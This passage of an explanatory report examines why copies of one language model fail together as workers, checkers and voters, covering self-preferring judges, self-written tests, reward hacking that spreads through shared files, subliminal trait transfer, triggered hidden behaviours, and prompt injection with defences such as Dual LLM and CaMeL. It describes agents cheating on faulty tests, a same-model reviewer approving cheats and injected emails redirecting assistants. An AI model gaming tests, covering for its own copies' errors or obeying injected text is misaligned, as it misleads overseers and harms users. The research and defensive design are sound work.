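| Both wrong, in fact | 200 | 20 |
| Same wrong answer | 100 | 16 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Correlation between their failures | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The stronger models are more alike by the first measure but less alike by the second. They give the same wrong answer to 16 questions, compared with 100 for the weaker models, and this count matters more than either measure to someone who relies on the answers.

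The tasks also differ in how many wrong answers they allow. A multiple-choice question offers a few, often including one written to be tempting. A strong model has already ruled out the implausible options, so its remaining errors may fall mostly on the tempting ones. A program can go wrong in many more ways, and the model isn't given a plausible wrong program to choose. The contest problems also came with reference solutions that the researchers could use to check the tests, so wrong answer keys should be less of a problem.

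The selection of models and problems may explain some of the rest. The leaderboards cover models of widely varying ability, and many of those on Hugging Face have the same underlying architecture. The code study had only twelve models, so one unusual model could determine the pattern. Its researchers also left out problems that most earlier AI-written programs had failed, and strong models would be most likely to fail together on those problems.

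The launch interceptor programs written by coding agents are consistent with both findings. Most pairs had no failures in common, but nearly all the versions that failed shared the circle mistake. As models improve, the number of shared errors can fall even while a larger proportion of the remaining errors is shared. Voting then has fewer mistakes to correct but removes a smaller fraction of them. To test whether this pattern is general, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of task and report how often each pair is wrong together and how often their wrong answers match.

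## When one copy checks another

A vote among copies fails on any question that most of them get wrong. A checker sees the worker's answer as well as the question, so it can reject a wrong answer even if it would have got the question wrong itself. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A worker that can't find them may guess 89 and 91. Another copy may be no better at finding the right pair, 83 and 97, but it needs only one multiplication to see that 89 × 91 is 8,099.

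Some answers are no easier to check than to produce. If a worker gives the wrong safety margin for a bridge, a checker without the building code in its context can rely only on the weights it shares with the worker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine kinds of task and found that checking helped most with mathematical and logical problems.

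### The miss rate on the worker's own errors

Let w be the probability that the worker's answer is wrong, and let m be the probability that the checker accepts the answer, given that it is wrong. Then

P(undetected error) = w × m.

The checker's miss rate, m, depends on which errors it sees. Suppose workers err 10 per cent of the time, and a checker misses 60 per cent of the errors its own model tends to make but only 10 per cent of other errors. A developer tests the checker on a set of mistakes, one-fifth of which are typical of its own model. The average miss rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent, so the developer expects 2 per cent of answers to be wrong and undetected. But if the worker is a copy of the checker and makes only errors typical of their model, the figure is 6 per cent.

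A second checker from the same model helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If each copy has an independent 60 per cent chance of missing each of these errors, two checkers together miss 36 per cent of them, and undetected errors fall to 3.6 per cent of answers. If every copy misses the same 60 per cent, the second checker changes nothing. The difficulty function describes both cases, with the worker's answer now part of the input x.

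### Judges and familiar answers

Early research on models as judges tested whether they gave their own writing higher marks. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models chose their own summaries more often than they could have if they all ranked the summaries the same way. GPT-4 also picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5 per cent of the time, and when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to do this better, those models' preference for their own work grew too. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preferences of both GPT models. Hiding the author's name would remove the influence of the label, but not any influence of a familiar style.

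A model's preference for its own answers isn't a fault when those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases in which the judge's own answer was better from cases in which it was worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was of the first kind. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly on questions that the judge had itself answered badly, and when strong models did err, they showed more of it than weak ones. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

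Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* describes a test in which nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own. After the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

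The researchers call this affinity bias, but it can arise without favouritism. A judge that has learned a false rule will accept answers from any model that follow the rule, and similar models are more likely to have learned the same rule. Kim, Garg and colleagues show a simple case by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Wrong answers that matched the key counted as right, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the model that supplied the key.

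Lu and colleagues measured how much final answers improve when the worker keeps trying until a checker accepts one. The improvement was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. Part of this difference arises because weaker models have more room to improve, while a model that is right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from checking its own answers. But more accurate models were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

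Some models' errors are also harder for any checker to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on checking advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both did worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's result could reflect a blind spot for its own work, or its errors could be harder for every model to find. To separate the two explanations, every checker has to judge every worker's errors.

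*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had produced them. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six still had higher odds of accepting their own errors, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those odds, a checker that accepts half of the other models' comparable errors would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

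Overall, the models accepted 71 per cent of their own wrong answers. That figure is a poor guide to stronger models, since nearly half of these checkers' verdicts were wrong, and they accepted far fewer wrong answers about everyday images. Comparing how often they accepted their own errors and others' errors is more informative, because it comes close to measuring the gap illustrated by the 60 and 20 per cent in the invented example. It also shows that giving the checker a fresh context and hiding who wrote the answer are not enough to close that gap.

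### The same error in someone else's words

Models sometimes miss an error only because it is in their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in this success rate when the error is in the model's response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's message and 28 per cent of errors in its own response has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning.

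Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these models' blind spot by 89 per cent, so they evidently had the knowledge to correct the errors. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a response that corrects itself. Examples written by reasoning models contain many such corrections.

This result may overstate the value of a fresh context, which presents the worker's answer as someone else's, because Tsui had planted the errors, and many were slips in sums that the models would normally get right. When Tsui used errors that models had really made and failed to correct, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, even when they were presented as someone else's. A model's real errors are much more likely to reflect something it doesn't know, and a new context doesn't add knowledge. Newer reasoning models may do better, and flagging an error is easier than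 finding the right answer. Even so, a developer who measures m with planted errors could get a figure that is far too low.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in a fresh session with reviews in the original session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. It found 27 per cent of the errors in a fresh session and 28 per cent in a single review in the original session. The fresh review raised fewer false alarms, but its lead on a score combining errors found and false alarms could have been due to chance. It clearly beat a second review in the original session. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of results because the records could not be verified, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

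If a fresh copy solves the problem without seeing the worker's answer, that answer cannot influence it. But the check then goes back to comparing two separate attempts, which misses any error they share. In the medical experiment, the second attempt repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79 per cent of cases.

Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. When the original answer and a second attempt differed, the model identified the smallest visible difference between them, such as whether a shadow is in the left or right lung. A fresh copy that had seen neither answer then looked at the image and reported only on that point, and a fixed rule turned its report into a verdict. This caught 24 per cent of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, but also overturned 12 per cent of the right ones. The method works only when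 the two attempts differ, so it can't catch an error they share.

Errors the checker misses do more harm when its verdict guides further work. In one test, the checker sent comments back to the worker for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the checker had accepted them. The worker corrected no more than 6 per cent.

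### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker from the same model doesn't always miss more errors than one from a different model. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. It got 52 right. Different reviewers then each judged all 100 solutions, and Flash-Lite had one chance to revise each solution a reviewer rejected.

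| Reviewer | Wrong answers accepted (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Right after revision (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| Same model | 7 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 0 | 52 |

The same-model reviewer missed 15 per cent of the errors, against 44 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Some of gpt-oss-20b's misses occurred because 16 per cent of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. But the same-model reviewer also rejected a third of the right answers. Those rejections did little damage only because the worker usually gave the same answer again. The worker changed a right answer in three cases, and each new answer was wrong.

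Which reviewer is better depends on what happens after a rejection. Tanveer prefers gpt-oss-20b, whose rejections led to more repairs, although the difference between 58 and 64 right answers could be chance. If every rejected answer went to a person instead, the same-model reviewer would send that person 59 answers and miss 7 wrong ones, while gpt-oss-20b would send 28 and miss 21. A checker that rejects everything misses no errors, so the miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

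### Tests by the model that wrote the code

Programmers usually check code by running it on test inputs and comparing the output with the expected output. Language models now often write both the code and the tests. A model that makes the coding agents' mistake about circles, for example, may write a test whose expected answer is that the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) do not fit inside a circle of radius 8. The faulty program will pass this test, and a correct program will fail it.

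Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the models write tests. Tests written in the same session as the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone. Showing the model the code in a fresh session removed most of the benefit, even if it also had the description. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly found that only 3 per cent of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

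A fresh context therefore helped, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to expose, and they did not compare these tests with tests by a different model. So we can't tell how many faults were missed because of a shared misreading and how many would have escaped any tester.

The tests ran well over 90 per cent of the lines in almost every condition, so the missed faults were not simply in code that the tests never reached. Tests often used an input that made the faulty program give a wrong output, but missed the fault because the expected output written in the test was also wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that even when models received inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, their tests detected at most about 30 per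 cent of the faults.

Human testers have a related problem. In *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, Shimeall and Leveson (1991) applied five techniques to separately written versions of one program: voting, testing, reading the code, automatic analysis of how data moves through it, and checks that programmers insert to run with the program. Knight and Leveson cited this study against the hope that more testing would remove coincident failures. A dissertation on the experiment, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, adds that most of the detected faults were each found by only one technique, and that the technique varied from fault to fault. This is a reason to vary the method of checking as well as the checker.

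### Proof checkers and running programs

Some checks don't rely on a model's judgement. Running a program shows what it outputs on a given input, whatever its author expected. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It rejects an invalid step even if every copy of a model finds the argument convincing. For errors of this kind, m is practically zero, whether or not the worker and the author of the proof are the same model.

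Running a program tests only the inputs somebody tries, while a proof can cover every possible input. But a proof establishes only the statement somebody wrote down. Smith, in *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques*, gives the example of proving that a sorting program always outputs a list in alphabetical order. A program that turns "pear, fig, apple" into "apple, apple, apple" satisfies that statement. The proof is valid, but the statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

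If a model writes the statement to be proved, the statement can contain the model's misreadings of the task. Suppose again that workers err on 10 per cent of tasks, and that three-quarters of these errors are slips in carrying out the task and one-quarter are misreadings of it. A proof checker removes all the slips. If the worker also writes the statement and misreads the task in the same way, the misreadings go undetected, leaving errors in 2.5 per cent of tasks. If a fresh copy writes the statement and repeats the worker's misreading in 60 per cent of those cases, undetected errors fall to 1.5 per cent of tasks. In the other 40 per cent of those cases, the program doesn't satisfy the statement, and the failed proof reveals the disagreement.

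The statement is often much shorter than the program or the proof, so a person may be able to compare it with the original request. For the town's bridge, software can check Worker B's arithmetic once the formula and the axle weights are fixed. Somebody still has to check that the formula describes how this bridge carries a load, and that Worker C looked up the safety margin for the right type of bridge.

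## What separate contexts remove and what the copies still share

Two copies of a model can fail together because one influenced the other or because something they share caused both to fail. Separate contexts remove only the first cause. A checker with a fresh context can't pick up a mistake from the worker's notes, but same-model judges still accept too many of their own model's errors.

### Influence and common cause

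Worker A's and Worker B's answers both depend on the model's weights, the instructions that both workers receive, and the task itself. Any of A's work that B reads can also affect B's answer. Separating the contexts removes this last influence but leaves the three shared ones.

Suppose the town's lorry weighs 40 tonnes. If A writes 4 in its notes by mistake and B copies the figure, the error passes from A to B along the sideways arrow, and isolation would have stopped it. If the town wrote 4, or if the model has learned a wrong rule about how axles spread a load, both can go wrong without any contact.

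With the sideways arrow gone, any correlation that remains between the workers' failures comes from the three upper circles.

The two sources can be very different in size. Suppose that one job in 100 has misleading instructions that make both workers fail, and that on all other jobs each worker has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake of its own. If B reads A's notes and copies half of A's mistakes, both are wrong on about 1.5 per cent of jobs. Isolation lowers this to 1.01 per cent, which removes about a third of the joint failures, and nearly all the rest come from the instructions. Multiplying the isolated workers' individual error rates, about 2 per cent each, would give an estimate of only 0.04 per cent.

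The effect of the remaining correlation depends on the design. It can help a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, but it can defeat a backup, as it did when Ariane 5's two identical units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared file

Agents can influence each other very strongly, even without a shared context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on commercial models. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, predictions and analysis in writing before it began.

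Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. For example, a test might expect an adding program to return 5 for 2 + 2. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the test, or by stopping to report the fault. It could also cheat, against its instructions, by adding a line that returned 5 for exactly those inputs.

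Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent had its own session and its own copy of the files, but it could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

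These agents had separate contexts, but one shared file connected them. In the diagram, this is an arrow from A to the file and another from the file to B. To cut the sideways arrow, a designer has to control shared files, memories and code repositories as well as direct messages.

Labelling bad work as bad did not stop agents from copying it either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer running on the same model approved only one of 172 cheats. The workers then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all of them labelled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the code shows a method that passes the test. A rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Deleting rejected work from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

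Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

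The gap between 44 and 2 per cent doesn't measure influence alone, because neighbours also worked on the same problem, and agents cheated much more on some problems than on others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though their networks also contained a planted cheater. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of influence. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record, cheating rose from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

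Vaid's experiments also contain a clear example of a common cause. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. No agent had influenced any other, so isolation could not have prevented the extra cheating.

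At these rates, if three workers all have the sentence and each sees the previous one's accepted code, all three cheat roughly 0.33 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 29 per cent of the time. Isolating the workers lowers this to about 3.5 per cent if every problem is equally tempting, though the figure is higher if some problems are more tempting than others. Deleting the sentence as well lowers it to about 0.02 per cent, again assuming equally tempting problems. The deletion helps because isolated workers still share the sentence, which a designer could easily overlook after separating them.

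Isolation also prevents workers from correcting each other. When one cheater appeared in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. An isolated worker that notices a faulty test, or a wrong figure in the town's request, can't warn the others. The designer can recover some of the benefit of such warnings by letting workers report problems to a person, who then corrects the instructions for all of them.

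Starting afresh also made agents less likely to carry cheating over from one problem to the next. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

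Not every model followed its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Susceptibility to teammates' influence thus depends on a model's weights, so all copies of a susceptible model share it.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, such as a devotion to whales or a belief that AI should dominate people. In one set-up, agents met briefly and lost their contexts between sessions, but the ideas persisted because the agents had written them into memory files. Some models readily adopted the belief in AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. A short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely stopped the spread. Shared instructions can therefore protect every worker at once, as well as mislead them.

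### A harmful disposition in the weights

If there is a 1 per cent chance that training has left the model with a tendency to approve unsafe bridges in every context, requiring three copies to approve leaves that risk at 1 per cent, because all three share the same weights. The risk would be one in a million if each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of having the tendency.

More generally, let q be the probability that the weights carry the tendency, and let s be the probability that a run of such a model acts on it. One worker acts harmfully with probability qs. If the three runs are independent once we fix the weights, then

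P(all three act harmfully) = q × s³.

Cubing the rate for one worker gives q³s³, which is too low by a factor of 1/q². With q = 0.01, the factor is 10,000, whatever s is.

The assumption that the tendency shows in every context is easy to challenge, because the first competent test would reveal such a tendency and the developer would probably not release the model. Even a tendency that shows in only one run in ten would rarely go undetected through much testing. If q, the probability that the model has a tendency of this one-in-ten kind, starts at 1 per cent and 50 test runs reveal nothing, q falls to about one in 19,000. This calculation assumes that the testers would recognise the harmful act and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The tendencies most likely to go undetected are therefore rare ones and ones that depend on something missing from the tests.

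Researchers can create tendencies of the second kind deliberately. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a model to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Anyone who tested it only with male names would have missed the switch to French. In a less artificial example, Vaid's agents cheated very little or a great deal depending on what was in the record, even though their weights were the same.

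A tendency that depends on context makes it less likely that three copies will act harmfully together, but how much less depends on whether their contexts differ in the way that matters:

| When a model with the tendency acts on it | One worker acts harmfully | All three do | Cube of the one-worker rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| In a random tenth of runs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
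| In every run on a tenth of jobs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

In the last row, something common to the whole job triggers the tendency in all three workers. It might be the client's name, the date, or a standard paragraph at the top of every worker's instructions. If the trigger appears in only one worker's documents, the other two will not act on it, and the requirement for three approvals works as the designer hoped. This is a good reason to give each worker only the information it needs. It is also why checking what all the copies' contexts have in common is more useful than counting the copies.

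The figures in the table are for one job, but the risk accumulates because the weights stay the same from job to job. If a model acts on the tendency in a random tenth of runs, all three copies will act harmfully on about one job in 1,000. Over 1,000 jobs, the chance that this happens at least once is 63 per cent if the model has the tendency. The overall chance is 0.63 per cent, nearly two-thirds of the 1 per cent chance that the model has the tendency. But over those jobs, individual copies of such a model would have acted harmfully about 300 times, mostly when the others did not. Requiring three copies therefore gives people time to discover the problem, provided that somebody investigates the disagreements instead of just accepting the safe outcome.

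Using three different models would help if their tendencies had unrelated origins. If two models each had a 1 per cent chance of a harmful tendency, the chance that both had one would then be 1 in 10,000. But developers often train one model on text written by another, which may pass on a tendency.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described how a model can pass a tendency to another copy through training text that has nothing to do with that tendency. They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then trained another copy of the same model on them. That copy came to favour owls too. They called the effect subliminal learning and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

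Dubiński and colleagues note that the preference passed between models that came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation. Making the "teacher" love owls is equivalent to a small change in its weights, which also affects the numbers it produces. If the "student" starts from the same weights, training it to imitate the numbers moves its weights partly in the same direction, so it also comes to love owls. In a model with different weights, the change that best imitates the numbers may be unrelated to owls.

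Later tests have weakened the claim that the models must share their starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models that differ in known ways, such as their starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students met this test, and the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When both starting weights and data order differed, 19 per cent met it, with a median rise of 0.8 points. In the OLMo family, the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models that differed in both starting weights and training data.

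So numbers can carry a preference between different models, but usually much more weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. The advantage of having the same model as teacher and student may also depend on the training method. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, instead of on numbers the teacher had written, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

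Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did obtain the effect while adjusting all the weights, so it can't be purely a product of LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when the prompt began with the standard instructions used in training, but in only 13 per cent without them. Copies in an isolation scheme often begin with identical standard instructions, which would give them all the same trigger.

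Students can also pick up more serious traits than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game that an agent can win only by hacking, such as by overwriting the position on the board. A student trained on this teacher's number lists tried to hack in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the untrained model. A student trained on numbers from the French-speaking teacher picked up part of the hidden rule, answering in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

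A judge's scores can also transmit a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained models on their own answers, using only scores from a judge with a hidden preference, and the models acquired that preference. They detected no transfer when a judge with the same preference ran on a different model. A developer who uses copies of a model to grade that model during training could therefore pass on a tendency that appears in none of the training text.

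### Why filtering the messages may not be enough

Workers in an isolation scheme read messages but don't normally train on them. Reading a list of numbers doesn't change a worker's weights, so subliminal learning is not in itself a leak between running workers. It becomes one if the developer later trains the model on records of their work.

It applies less directly to ordinary messages. A filter that searches for suspicious meaning may pass text that affects another copy of the model. The Decoder, a news site, reports that AI classifiers did not reliably detect the hidden traits in Cloud and colleagues' data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models learned a preference from faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicted the preference. A preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points after training on unrelated text and by about 18 after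 training on text that contradicted it. In *Thought Virus* (2026), Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues found that a weak bias can also pass along a chain of copies through their messages alone, without training.

A designer can limit how much information a message can carry without judging what it means. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among four categories carries two. A list of 100 three-digit numbers can carry almost 1,000 bits, although it may look equally harmless. Ordinary software can enforce the limit by rejecting anything except the permitted answers, so enforcement doesn't depend on noticing a suspicious pattern. The limit can't ensure that an answer is right, and many short messages can together carry as much as a long one. Copies might also arrive at matching behaviour without exchanging any messages, which no filter can prevent.

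### Keeping malicious text away from the tools

Such limits are most useful when someone is trying to get past the filter. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email telling an assistant to forward the user's private messages. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and may follow both.

Adding another copy to look for such attacks is a weak defence, because the attacker chooses the input. The value of the difficulty function θ(x) at that input therefore matters more than its average. A detector might catch 99 per cent of the attacks in a test set, but an attacker can keep trying until some wording x gets through. For this reason the software developer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, calls 99 per cent "a failing grade" in security. If the wording fools 95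 per cent of runs, it will fool three copies at once on 86 per cent of attempts.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the assistant into two model runs and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged run receives the user's request and can use tools, for instance to send email. The quarantined run reads untrusted text and has no tools. Both runs can use the same weights.

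Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged run sends the controller a command to fetch the email. The controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged run then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, sends the request to the quarantined run and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged run sends a command to display $VAR2 to the user, without having received the text of the email or the summary.

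If the email contains the instruction "delete everything", the quarantined run may well be fooled, but it can't delete anything, and the privileged run never sees the instruction. Willison's rule is that no output from the quarantined run may reach the privileged run, with one exception. If the output has to be one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that it is and then pass it on.

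Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design in 2025. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged run correctly plans to find the address and send the document there. But an attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined run return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

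Their own system, CaMeL, keeps the two runs and also tracks where values come from. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged run writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program line by line and tags every value with its source and who may read it. An address extracted from the meeting notes inherits the notes' tags. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted addresses. If Bob's supposed address came from an untrusted document and isn't on the user's list, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

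Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *CaMeLoT* that an injected instruction can then change only the value of a variable. It can't instruct the privileged run. This protection doesn't require the two runs to make different mistakes. Even if a particular email misleads every copy of the model every time, the quarantined run still has no tools and the interpreter still applies the policy.

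Other parts of the system do rely on a model's judgement:

| What the user wants | What it depends on | If every copy errs alike |
|---|---|---|
| The email's text never reaches the privileged run | The controller or interpreter | Still holds |
| The quarantined run sends and deletes nothing | It has no tools | Still holds |
| Documents don't go to unapproved addresses | Tags and a policy in code | Still holds, if the policy is right |
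| The plan does what the user asked | The privileged run | Can fail |
| The address really is Bob's | The quarantined run | Can fail |
| The summary is accurate | The quarantined run | Can fail |

An attacker can still exploit the lower half of the table. A false summary may persuade the user to do something foolish without any tool use. In Willison's example, the summary asks the user to paste scrambled text into a website, and that text contains the user's private data. If two approved people are called Bob, a manipulated quarantined run can also choose the wrong one without breaking the policy.

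The guarantees in the upper half depend on the code and the policies being right. A design mistake in the interpreter is a solid fault, so it will recur on every run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a plan. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking the user for permission, and people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading, which makes human approval a weak safeguard.

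CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time, which makes some rules hard to express, such as a security team's requirement that every incident have a ticket that somebody eventually closes. Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks all possible paths through a plan against such rules before the plan begins. The program uses fixed logic and does not rely on a model's judgment. But their system can also use a language model to translate the user's request into formal rules, and if the model mistranslated the request, the program would correctly check the plan against the wrong rule.

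These designs also protect only against text from outside. They treat the privileged run, which has the tools and writes the plan, as trusted. If its weights carry a harmful disposition, keeping the email out of its context won't help. The policies then limit the damage only where they forbid the harmful action. They would block a document sent to a stranger but not a misleading message sent to someone on the approved list.

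Firm limits make an assistant less capable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes reliable guarantees as unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current language models, so it proposes narrower agents that can do only certain things.

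The town could apply the same idea to its bridge. An engineer could set a maximum weight in the barrier's control software and give none of the workers access to the setting. If the limit were 30 tonnes, the barrier would stop a 40-tonne lorry even if all three copies approved it. For a 25-tonne lorry, the town would still depend on the copies' judgement and on whether the engineer had chosen the right limit.
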